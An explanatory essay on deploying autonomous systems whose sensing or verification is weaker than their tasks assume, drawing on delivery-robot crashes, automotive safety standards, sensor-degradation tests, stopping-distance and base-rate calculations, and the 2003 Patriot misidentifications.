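# Deploying AI systems whose sensing or verification is weaker than the task assumes

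## What it means for sensing to fall short of the task

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Whoever assigns the task makes assumptions about what the system can detect, identify or confirm, such as that a driverless car will detect a pedestrian at night, that an air-defence battery can tell an airliner from a bomber, or that a software agent is deleting the database its user meant. These tasking assumptions are often partly false, and organisations deploy the system anyway, sometimes for good reasons. The problem is older than machine learning. It arose in railways, shipping, aviation and air defence with the use of radar and simple automatic controls, and many of the methods for handling it come from those fields.

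Suppose a city has approved a wheeled robot to deliver meals along its pavements on clear evenings. One night fog comes in, orders pile up, and the operator sends the robot out anyway. The foggy night is invented, but robots like this are already in use. Avride runs them in three Philadelphia neighbourhoods from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas*. They travel at about 5 miles per hour and navigate with cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Avride says they can work in rain and snow, and it keeps a remote team for emergencies.

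### Four kinds of shortfall

In the fog, the robot may not detect an object. For example, if a child's scooter lies across the pavement and the sensors return a signal too faint for the software to register, the robot drives on as if the way were clear.

A system can also detect an object but misidentify it. For example, it might label something low and grey at the kerb a litter bin when it is a person crouching to tie a shoe. Identification means deciding what an object is or whose it is, and whose it is matters most in war. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down allied aircraft after classifying them as missiles. Human crews ran those batteries, which used older automation and no machine learning.

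The robot may also act on stale or unconfirmed information. It correctly recognised a green crossing signal four seconds ago, then fog hid the light, and it crosses on the strength of the old reading. Or its map shows an open pavement that a contractor closed this afternoon. What is missing here is verification: checking a belief against separate or fresher evidence before acting on it. (Software engineers also use the word for mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which is a different thing.)

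Finally, the robot may not detect that its view has shrunk from forty metres to eight, and so keep its normal speed. This shortfall does the most damage because it blocks the remedies for the others. A robot that detects the fog can slow down, stop or call for help. The degradation monitor judges whether sensing is still good enough, and US regulators have been examining whether Tesla's is adequate after crashes in glare and fog.

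Real collisions combine these shortfalls. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article reprinted by the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, describes two in Chicago. In one, on 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot went through the glass wall of a bus shelter. Ali Kashani, the company's chief executive, said that three sensors had failed simultaneously, when normally one would catch what another missed. "Failed" is imprecise, because AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of such events, reports that all three sensor systems failed to detect the wall, which suggests that nothing was broken. Clear glass caused all three to miss the wall at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In such a failure, the robot gets no warning from a disagreement between its sensors.

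Two days later a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. The company said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to steer around a shelter post by going through the shelter. This looks more like a person assuming a gap was open without checking than a machine failing to detect the glass.

### From sensor to action

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar do the sensing. In the next stage, perception, software turns their data into a "world model", an account of what is present, where it is and how it moves. The decision stage uses the world model to choose a path or an action, which motors, brakes or weapons then carry out.

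The system is vulnerable at the point where understanding feeds into deciding. Molloy and McDermid argue that the decision stage has to treat the world model as the truth because it has no other source to check it against. Even a flawless planner will therefore plan something dangerous if its model is bad enough. They say a system is in a "hazardous internal system state" when its model of its surroundings, or of its own state, differs significantly from reality. The word "significantly" is needed because every model is approximate and lags slightly behind the world.

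Suppose the image classifier gives the grey shape of the crouching person a score of 0.55 for "litter bin" and 0.40 for "person". The tracking software keeps only the higher-scoring label and writes "litter bin, 6 metres, stationary" into the world model. The planner reads that entry and picks a path half a metre from the object, which is ample clearance for a bin, and the motors follow the path precisely. Each later stage worked correctly on the input it received, but the 0.40 score for "person" never reached the planner.

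Some designers also pass the scores along, but the scores are themselves weak evidence. A network may classify an object as a pedestrian with 93% certainty, but Molloy and McDermid caution that such figures often lack a sound statistical basis and tend to be too high on inputs that were rare in the training data. The planner would then receive a number that looks like a probability but may not match how often the network is right.

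Errors can also change in kind as they pass from one stage of a system to the next. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, with a human safety operator at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. In the seconds before the crash the software reclassified her repeatedly. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and predicted her path afresh, so the unstable labels led to errors about her motion. At one point it treated her as travelling along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. According to Molloy and McDermid, it recognised her only 1.2 seconds before impact. The wrong labels would probably have mattered less if the software had kept the record of her movement.

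Molloy and McDermid list ten ways in which a world model can deviate from the scene, including objects that appear late, flicker in and out, or seem to approach when they are moving away. Most are forms of two basic errors. A miss is a real object that the system does not report. A false alarm is a report of a hazard or target where there is none. For example, a system for guiding aircraft along taxiways picked up the joins in the concrete as well as the painted lines, and a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the system wrongly labels as hazards or targets. Adjusting the system to reduce misses raises this rate. If an operator lowers the threshold, the score at which a robot stops for a possible person, the robot will hit fewer people but stop for more wisps of fog. Fog tends to worsen both errors at once because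 it brings the scores for people and for empty air closer together, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

Whether an error is dangerous depends on the situation. The phantom truck in the clouds would disappear as the car drove on, but a phantom that makes a car brake on a busy road can cause a rear-end collision.

### Failed sensors, degraded sensors and unfamiliar conditions

If a robot's camera cable comes loose, the software receives no images. This kind of sensor failure is easy to notice because the data are missing. Total camera failure is now fairly rare, according to Molloy and McDermid. Intermittent faults are less well controlled, and software has difficulty identifying faults in a camera's analogue circuitry while the machine is running.

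A degraded sensor keeps sending plausible data. *Handling change during operation*, guidance on automated driving by Gadd, an Oxford researcher who works largely on radar, shows a lidar's range shrinking as rainfall rises from zero to 9 and then 17 millimetres an hour. The signal may not reveal a fault, because the lidar receives few returns from far away, as it would on an open street. Cameras perform worse in poor light and sudden snow. Radar is unaffected by lighting and holds up better in bad weather, but it can't replace a camera for reading traffic signals.

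Sensing can also fall short when the sensor works perfectly but the trained model behind it receives input its training did not prepare it for. Molloy and McDermid reproduce a case in which a Tesla's camera took a good picture of the moon, but the software labelled it an amber traffic light.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several conditions that "unfamiliar" can cover, using the example of a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The aircraft may be in conditions the system wasn't designed for. The image may differ from the training images in form (different light or weather) or in content (a new kind of object). Or the model may get the image wrong. These problems don't always occur together, since a model can handle an image quite unlike its training data and fail on one that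 closely resembles it. A monitor that looks for strange inputs will therefore catch only some errors, and one that only checks the weather will catch fewer still.

The 2022 text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguishes hazards caused by a malfunction from hazards that arise without any system fault, such as missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight. The sensing may therefore have been inadequate even if an accident investigator finds no malfunction.

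### Operating limits and what happens beyond them

A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include place, weather, time of day, speed and the kind of traffic. The robot's domain includes clear evenings but not fog, so the operator could tell that the foggy trip was outside it by looking out of the window before departure.

A robot's sensing can fall short even in conditions its domain allows. Both Chicago crashes happened in daylight under cloud at about 35 degrees Fahrenheit, which few people would call extreme. In an article reprinted by GRASP Lab, Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, pointed out that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier for a robot to detect, while a rainstorm can hide the glass by washing it clean. A rule that kept robots indoors in snow and let them out after rain would be backwards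 for this hazard. People define these domains, and the conditions that are bad for people don't always match those that are bad for sensors.

Fallback is what the system does once it can no longer perform the task as intended. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for road vehicles, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the system may ask a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. At Levels 4 and 5 it must be able to complete the fallback alone. SAE treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. SAE also allows a vehicle to leave its design domain temporarily while it performs the fallback. This is unavoidable, but it means the robot in fog has to find a safe place to stop using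 the same sensors that the fog has impaired.

A degraded mode is a planned way of continuing with reduced capability. SAE International uses the narrower term "limp-home mode" for a vehicle performing its fallback with limited speed or steering. Serve Robotics made a similar change after its crash, and its robots now slow down near bus shelters. Known locations trigger the slowdown, so it doesn't help robots avoid unmapped glass.

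The fallback aims for a minimal risk condition, which SAE International and the European Commission both define for vehicles as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Aircraft need some other stable state. A stopped system can still be unsafe, as when a robot halts halfway across a crossing. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving instead uses the term "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the regulation's reporting annex, notes that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches this condition in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define "unsafe place". Such reports may therefore omit unsafe stops, which matters when using them to count successful fallbacks.

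### Why organisations deploy anyway

Companies usually deploy systems with inadequate sensing for financial reasons. Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* reports that Coco Robotics expects its newer robots to serve more neighbourhoods at lower cost than conventional delivery, and to be available in extreme weather, late at night and when human workers are hard to find. Darkness and storms also make cameras and lidar less reliable. Demand for the robots peaks when their sensing is weakest, which makes the fog in the example commercially realistic.

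Urgency can also lead people to use a system whose sensing falls short. A rescue team searching a collapsed building will not wait for a drone that has been tested in dust. Sometimes there is no better alternative, and a clinic with no specialist on duty may prefer an imperfect image reader to none. In war, the enemy creates the gap deliberately by jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator, or the satellite signals the drone navigates by. The drone then has to act alone when it can no longer confirm where it is and what it has found.

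Tasks also widen after approval. Semafor reports that Coco's new robot can leave the pavement for streets and bike lanes, where the law allows, at up to 13 miles per hour. Suppose fog cuts detection to 10 metres. At 5 miles per hour, the robot has about four and a half seconds before it reaches an obstacle at that distance. At 13, it has 1.7 seconds and carries nearly seven times the kinetic energy for the same weight. The same sensors may therefore be good enough for the pavement but inadequate for the bike lane. The system can also change while the task stays the same, since manufacturers send software updates over the air and a vehicle may behave differently from one day to the next.

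### Compared with what

The sensible test of a deployment is to compare it with the realistic alternatives, including not deploying. None of these reasons settles whether it is acceptable, and neither does the existence of a gap, because people also miss things in fog. Regulators have moved towards a version of this test. The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the design domain. The draft UN regulation requires automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

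Both rules compare the machine with a human driver, but a human driver is only one of several alternatives to the delivery robot. The restaurant could send a bicycle courier, who also sees badly in fog and can get hurt. It could send a car, which is heavier and faster than any delivery robot, or it could wait an hour. Kashani argues that every robot trip replaces a car trip. This is a good argument where it is true, but it needs evidence of how the meal would otherwise have travelled. The harm from waiting also varies enormously, from a cold dinner for the restaurant to the possible loss of a building that an air-defence crew is defending.

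An average can also hide worse results in particular conditions. Over a year, a robot fleet might injure fewer people than couriers do, but more on foggy nights, when the relevant comparison is between robots and couriers in fog. The European definition is based on comparable situations but applies only within the design domain, and the robot is already outside it. The operator therefore has to make the comparison using whatever measurements exist of what the robot detects in fog.

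## Listing what the task assumes and measuring what the sensors deliver

Suppose tests show that the delivery robot detects obstacles at 8 metres in fog. The operator can't tell whether that is enough, because the task "take this meal to the customer" doesn't specify a distance. To work out what the task requires, the operator breaks it into the decisions the robot makes on the way, such as setting off, passing a person, crossing a road and handing over the meal. For each decision, the operator lists the tasking assumptions, which state what the robot must detect, identify or confirm, and give numbers for the required range, speed and reliability.

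Suppose the robot has to cross a side road 7 metres wide. At 5 miles per hour this takes just over 3 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 42 metres in that time, or about 55 metres if the robot needs another second to register the car and move off. The robot must therefore be able to detect a car 55 metres away before it starts to cross. Its detection range is too short both in fog, at 8 metres, and on a clear evening, at 40 metres. Slowing down, the usual remedy in fog, increases the range it needs. At half the speed the robot spends twice as long in the road and must detect the car from nearly 100 metres.

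The reliability a task requires depends on how much harm the operator can accept and how often the decision comes up. If a fleet of robots makes 4,000 crossings a day, and a car is approaching at one crossing in ten, then missing one car in a thousand means a robot rolls out in front of a car about every two and a half days.

Sensor range doesn't apply to a software agent, but its information can be out of date. Before it deletes a database, it must confirm which database the user meant, whether a live service still depends on it and whether a backup exists. Someone has to decide how old the information behind each check may be.

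For each assumption on the list, the operator then measures what the sensors deliver in every condition the system will meet, including conditions outside the design domain that someone may still send it into.

### Harm without a fault

The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction, on the assumption that the function is safe when everything works as intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) later issued ISO 21448 for the hazards that remain when nothing has broken. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies".

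These come in two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, as when a system can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put it in the specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the equipment can do, such as a sensor's range. In the operator's list, the first is a missing row and the second is a row with too low a number. Testing against the list will find only the performance insufficiencies.

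A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness in classification already existed, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. Engineers call a condition a potential triggering condition until they have shown that it can start the dangerous behaviour.

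Harm may need more than one trigger. ISO describes a highway assistance system that relies on the driver to watch the road and uses a cabin camera to check that they do. Harm follows only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly while another makes the camera miss that the driver has stopped paying attention. The camera therefore needs its own row in the list, because a safeguard that relies on sensing also depends on assumptions.

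Foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching a system on outside its design domain, also counts as a potential triggering condition. The makers of the delivery robot should likewise analyse a foggy trip in advance, since an operator with a queue of orders is quite likely to attempt one.

In ISO's process, engineers first specify the function, identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the design or restrict the function, and test it in known and unknown scenarios, with a separate step for verifying the sensing. Monitoring continues once the vehicle is in use. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers turn the list into tests. They start from the design domain, identify triggering conditions, build scenarios around them and derive concrete test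 cases.

ISO 21448 provides a framework, but its users must set the numbers. Its example of an acceptable risk is "one accident per X km", with X to come from traffic statistics. The standard covers only series-production road vehicles (other than mopeds) and excludes cybersecurity threats, so anyone applying it to a military drone would have to add enemy jamming to the list of conditions. ISO is drafting a similar standard for earth-moving machinery, and a second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's project record.

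### Finding the ways perception can go wrong

Engineers need a way to find insufficiencies they haven't already encountered. Molloy and McDermid adapted one from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study. In the original method, analysts take each flow through a plant's pipes and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. Molloy and McDermid ask similar questions about the information flowing out of a perception system.

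1. The analysts start from hazards that someone has already identified for the whole vehicle, such as hitting the car in front. They wait until the designers have chosen the sensors and the machine-learning approach, so that the analysis matches the real design.
2. They break the service into capabilities and functions, down to the pieces of information each one uses. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, uses the distance to the vehicle ahead and its relative speed.
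3. They describe a scenario: the type of road, the system's goal, any limits on weather, who is involved, what starts the sequence, and what success and failure look like.
4. They apply ten guidewords to each piece of information: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, reverse, early, late and intermittent.
5. For each deviation, they record the hazard (if there is one), the situation, the consequences and the likely causes. Where the deviation matters, they write a safety requirement to prevent it or limit the damage.

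Molloy and McDermid changed the traditional set of guidewords slightly. They dropped "before" and "after" because the contents of the world model matter more to them than the order in which objects entered it. They added "intermittent" for objects that disappear and reappear, or change label from one image to the next, as happened before the Uber crash in Tempe.

Applying "reverse" to the distance between a cruise-control radar and the car ahead would put that car behind the radar, which is physically impossible. The software should therefore be required to detect and reject such values. This requirement is worth writing down even though it sounds obvious, because Molloy and McDermid recall a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

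The method has some practical weaknesses. The number of combinations grows quickly, and the effect of a deviation can differ between modes, such as holding a steady speed and pulling away from a standstill. Molloy and McDermid also analyse one type of sensor at a time and leave common-cause failures for later work, so analysts would need an extra step to notice that a robot's sensors can all miss clear glass at the same time. The worksheet also has no column for frequency. Analysts can use it to show that detecting a stopped car late is dangerous, but they still have to calculate how much delay is safe.

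### How far ahead a car must detect an obstacle

For a stopped car in the lane ahead, detection is too late if it happens inside the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the obstacle becoming detectable and the brakes taking effect, and a is the deceleration. At 30 m/s (67 mph), with a delay of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 30 metres before it starts to slow and another 75 metres while braking. Anyone who deploys it at that speed assumes it will detect a stopped car from 105 metres, whether or not they have written that down.

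Now suppose fog cuts reliable detection to 60 metres. If the car keeps going at 30 m/s, it will hit the obstacle at about 23 m/s (52 mph). To find the highest speed at which it can stop, set the stopping distance to 60:

v + v²/12 = 60, so v² + 12v − 720 = 0, and v = −6 + √756 ≈ 21.5 m/s

The safe speed is now about 48 mph. Detection range has fallen by 43% but the safe speed by only 28%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

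The calculation treats 60 metres as a guarantee. If the car detects the obstacle by that distance in only 95% of approaches, then at 21.5 m/s it has no margin in the other 5%. Detection at 50 metres would mean a collision at about 11 m/s (25 mph), and detection at 40 metres a collision at 15.5 m/s (35 mph). The 95% figure alone doesn't give a new safe speed, since that depends on how late the late detections are. Suppose further tests in the same fog gave these results:

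| Share of approaches with the obstacle detected by this distance | Distance | Highest speed that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 m | 21.5 m/s (48 mph) |
| 99% | 50 m | 19.2 m/s (43 mph) |
| 99.9% | 40 m | 16.7 m/s (37 mph) |

An operator who can accept one failure in a thousand approaches should therefore limit the car to 16.7 m/s. Confirming that failure rate takes thousands of trials. If the road is also wet and braking falls to 4 m/s², the limit drops to 14.3 m/s (32 mph). A single condition can affect both the range the sensors deliver and the range the task needs.

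The tester also has to state whether the 95% is the success rate of a single scan or of a whole approach. It should be the rate for whole approaches, because one missed scan makes the next miss more likely. A lidar may scan ten times a second, and neither fog nor a car's dark colour changes much in a tenth of a second. If misses were independent, a 95% success rate per scan would mean that two scans in a row both miss only 1 time in 400. The second scan would add only about 2 metres of travel, so the safe speed would barely change. Multiplying the miss rates this way will probably make the system look much better than it is.

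### What a measurement programme looks like

*Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) measured how wear, dirt and bad repairs affect car sensors. The researchers worked at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, with funding from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They studied damage that builds up over time and left out passing weather such as fog.

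The team imitated each kind of damage on panels placed in front of a sensor. For cameras and lidar, they sandblasted clear acrylic to imitate pitting and scratches and coated it with silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. Other panels had shellac, tint or a deposit from off-gassing material. For radar, they used plastic panels with blacktop, spruce needles, epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy or, to imitate a poor repair, body filler over metal mesh. They applied most treatments at three strengths.

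They mounted four radars, four lidars and two cameras on a Chevrolet Impala and drove it on a test track with a second Impala as the target. In some runs the test car closed on the moving target and then fell back, and in others it weaved towards the parked target. Satellite positioning on both cars gave their true locations to within about 10 centimetres.

At 13 metres, heavy sandblasting cut the number of points the most expensive lidar returned from the target to 62, down from 2,050. Most treatments didn't change the camera's maximum range, but shellac of any strength stopped it from identifying the target in three of the four manoeuvres. More damage didn't always make sensing worse. One radar registered the target more often behind the heaviest layer of filler than behind the lighter ones, possibly because only the strongest reflections got through. A tester therefore can't measure only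 the mildest and most severe damage and assume that all other results fall between them.

Some sensors fell short of their specifications even when nothing was covering them. Two of the radars were specified to detect objects beyond 75 metres, but while the test car was weaving, they did not track the parked car until it was within 40 metres. An engineer who relied on the data sheet would have overestimated their range in that test by at least 35 metres.

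Stowe and colleagues then put the panels on three production cars. With the radar covered and the camera clear, each car drove at 25 mph towards a soft dummy vehicle. Two of them warned and braked every time. The third neither warned nor braked with six of the fourteen coverings, including some that had only a small effect in the sensor tests, so bench tests of a sensor can't replace tests of the vehicle. Adaptive cruise control kept working on all three cars. The team suggests that the cars process radar signals differently, and that combining radar with the camera may hide damage to one of them.

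The cars also differed in whether they reported the problem, which is what US regulators have been asking about Tesla's monitoring. With its radar heavily covered, the car that failed to brake took about 15 minutes and three test runs to display a fault. Another displayed warnings during the braking tests, and the third never displayed any, though it never failed to brake.

These results come from unusually easy conditions. The track was uncluttered and had one target. For sensors that output raw points, the analysts used satellite positioning to pick out the points belonging to the target, help that a car on the road doesn't get. They tested emergency braking at low speed for safety, and the lane-keeping tests had one run per condition. The study is good evidence that a given kind of damage can disable a function, but it can't show how often this happens on the road.

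### Why average accuracy hides the gap

Suppose a fleet of cars makes 10,000 approaches to stopped vehicles, 9,700 in clear weather and 300 in fog. At 60 metres, the cars miss one vehicle in clear weather and 15 in fog, which is the 5% miss rate from the stopping-distance example. The operator can truthfully report 99.8% detection, although 15 of the 16 misses happened in 3% of the approaches. The other 285 approaches in fog count as successes, but at 30 m/s a car that first detects the obstacle at 60 metres still hits it at 23 m/s. In a month with 3,000 of the 10,000 approaches in fog, the detection rate would fall to 98.5% without any change in the cars.

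Test conditions often inflate the average too. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) reported that most publicly available evaluations of driver assistance took place in idealised weather, at favourable times of day and with sensors in good condition.

Crash records can suggest which conditions to test separately. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), by PARTS, a partnership between car makers and NHTSA, examined 495,253 crashes in which one vehicle struck another from behind. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking were overrepresented in these crashes on curves and wintry surfaces. This doesn't show that their sensors failed, because PARTS could not tell whether the braking system was switched on, and a car on ice may detect the vehicle ahead and still slide into it.

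*When and How Severely* (2026), a study of sensor noise in AI driving models, argues that two disturbances with the same mean error in the car's path can carry different risks, because one may produce mostly mild deviations and the other more severe ones. A single noise limit can also be too strict, as the study's overall limit was in four of its six scenarios.

The remedy is to require a pass in each condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for a lidar detector. Where the data can't support a pass, one remedy is to record more independent data in that condition. The paper's main target limits only false detections, so it recommends a second target for missed objects. It also notes that if a single detection threshold passes in every condition, the car doesn't need to identify the condition while driving. Separate thresholds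 for fog and clear weather would require the car to tell when it is in fog, which is another assumption to add to the task's list.

The table below gives such a list for a car that must stop for vehicles ahead and stay in its lane. The clear-weather and fog figures are invented, and the rest are measurements from Stowe and colleagues.

| Tasking assumption | Condition | Measured performance | Gap |
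|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a stopped vehicle by 105 m in 99.9% of approaches | Clear and dry | 99.9% by 105 m (invented) | None at 30 m/s |
| Same | Fog, dry road | 95% by 60 m, 99.9% by 40 m (invented) | 65 m short at 30 m/s; limit speed to 16.7 m/s |
| Same | Snow | Not measured | Unknown; treat as unverified |
| The radar tracks a parked car from 75 m | Car weaving, clean sensor | Two radars did not track it until within 40 m | At least 35 m |
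| The camera detects both lane lines | Straight, evenly lit track, clean camera | One car missed the dashed left line about 60% of the time | No dependable lane warning on the left |
| The car brakes for a stopped vehicle | Radar behind a thin layer of steel-reinforced epoxy, 25 mph | One car of three neither warned nor braked | Function lost on that car |
| The car promptly reports a blocked radar | Radar behind a thick layer of steel-reinforced epoxy | One car took about 15 minutes | About 15 minutes without a warning |

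## Deciding when an identification is good enough to act on

The chance that an identification is right depends on how common targets are among the objects the system looks at, as well as on how often the system makes mistakes. Suppose tests show that a system wrongly labels one harmless object in a thousand as a target. This doesn't mean its target reports are 99.9% likely to be right, and if real targets are rare, the chance can be much lower. A track test can't show how common targets will be in use, because the testers choose the mix of objects.

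### Why most reports of a rare target can be false

Take N objects, of which a share p are real targets. The system identifies a share s of the real targets (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels a share f of the harmless objects (its false alarm rate). It therefore reports N·p·s real targets and N·(1 − p)·f harmless objects. Its positive predictive value, or PPV, is the number of real targets it reports divided by everything it reports:

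PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is often easier to use with odds, meaning the ratio of real targets to harmless objects:

odds after a report = p/(1 − p) × s/f

The ratio s/f measures how strongly a report counts as evidence, and it depends on the system and the viewing conditions. The prior odds, p/(1 − p), depend on where the system is working. A system that catches every target and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 multiplies the prior odds by 1,000. If one object in ten is a target, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 111:1, and about 99% of the system's reports are right. If one object in 100,000 is a target, the odds reach only about 1:100, and about 99% of its reports are wrong.

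Doctors face this problem whenever they screen healthy people. The American College of Physicians (2018) summarised a trial in Western Australia in which software graded retinal photographs of 193 patients with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The software correctly cleared 92% of the patients without the disease, but only 2 of the 17 patients it flagged for referral (12%) had it.

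A much larger programme in India shows the effect of the base rate within a single system. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked Google's retinal software against specialists. For severe retinopathy, which 3.7% of patients had, the software caught 97.0% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 3.6%. Its PPV, the share of its positive reports that were right, was 50.7%. For a wider category of sight-threatening disease, it missed slightly more cases and had a slightly higher false alarm rate, but its PPV rose to 67.9% because 10.1% of patients had such disease. If severe retinopathy were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of the software's reports of it would be right.

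### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose batteries combine a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. A battery could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how it performed. The United States and four allies deployed about 60 batteries. In 30 days they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. Over the same period coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots fired at friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed three aircrew. (In a third incident, a US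 aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.)

The first victims were the two crew of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because its flight profile met the computer's criteria for one when it began its descent. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

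The computer also used IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The Tornado didn't answer. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted form called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, possibly because it had no direct link to its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Its equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight.

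A missing reply is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that friendly transponders fail to reply 5% of the time. Since a missile never replies, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 20. But with 9 missiles among 41,000 sorties, the prior odds were about 1 to 4,600, so silence alone raises them only to about 1 to 230. The rest of the evidence had to come from the flight profile, which was also weak because the criteria were broad. The true failure rate may have been worse than 5%. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, that many training exercises had already shown this, and that it remained puzzled why nobody had built enough support to fix it properly.

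American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their rules. The British inquiry also listed the failed transponder as a contributory factor, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes, the battery's isolation and the crew's training. The British list is more useful to anyone deploying a similar system, because transponders will sometimes fail and the other factors determined what would happen when one did.

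On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same error. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered two missiles fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

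Agreement between the two batteries adds evidence only to the extent that their reports can go wrong separately. If each of two independent reports multiplies the odds of a missile by 1,000, together they multiply them by a million. But if whatever misled the first battery was bound to mislead the second, the multiplier stays at 1,000. The two batteries were watching the same aircraft with the same type of system. Central Command did not explain in its summary how they mistook it for a missile, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how much of the error they shared.

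### What false alarm rate the war required

Suppose the Patriot recognises every real missile but wrongly labels 1 friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. On the board's figures of 41,000 sorties and 9 missiles, it would report 41 false targets and 9 real ones, so only 18% of its missile identifications would be right. The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates.

| False alarm rate per sortie | Expected false targets | Share of identifications that are right |
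|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 223,000 | 0.18 | 98% |
| 1 in 800,000 | 0.05 | 99.4% |

To expect fewer than one false target in the whole war, a commander needs an error rate below about 1 in 41,000. At that rate, if the errors are independent, there is still a 63% chance of at least one false target. For a 95% chance of none, the rate has to be about 1 in 800,000.

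The PPV also depends on how many real targets are counted. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that batteries had not fired at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Including those six brings the count to 15 and raises the PPV at a rate of 1 in 1,000 to 27%.

The batteries engaged wrongly twice in 41,000 sorties, or 1 in 20,500, which is much better than 1 in 1,000. Nine of their eleven engagements were against real missiles. But a count of firings leaves out the false labels that crews didn't act on. CBS-11 News (2004), a television station whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, said it had evidence of friendly aircraft showing up on Patriot radars as incoming threats. The count also combines two labels with different records. Patriots fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles,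 and nine were real. The Tornado is the only supposed anti-radiation missile in the board's account. If Iraq launched no anti-radiation missiles, the PPV of that label was zero, and lowering the false alarm rate without eliminating false alarms would not have raised it.

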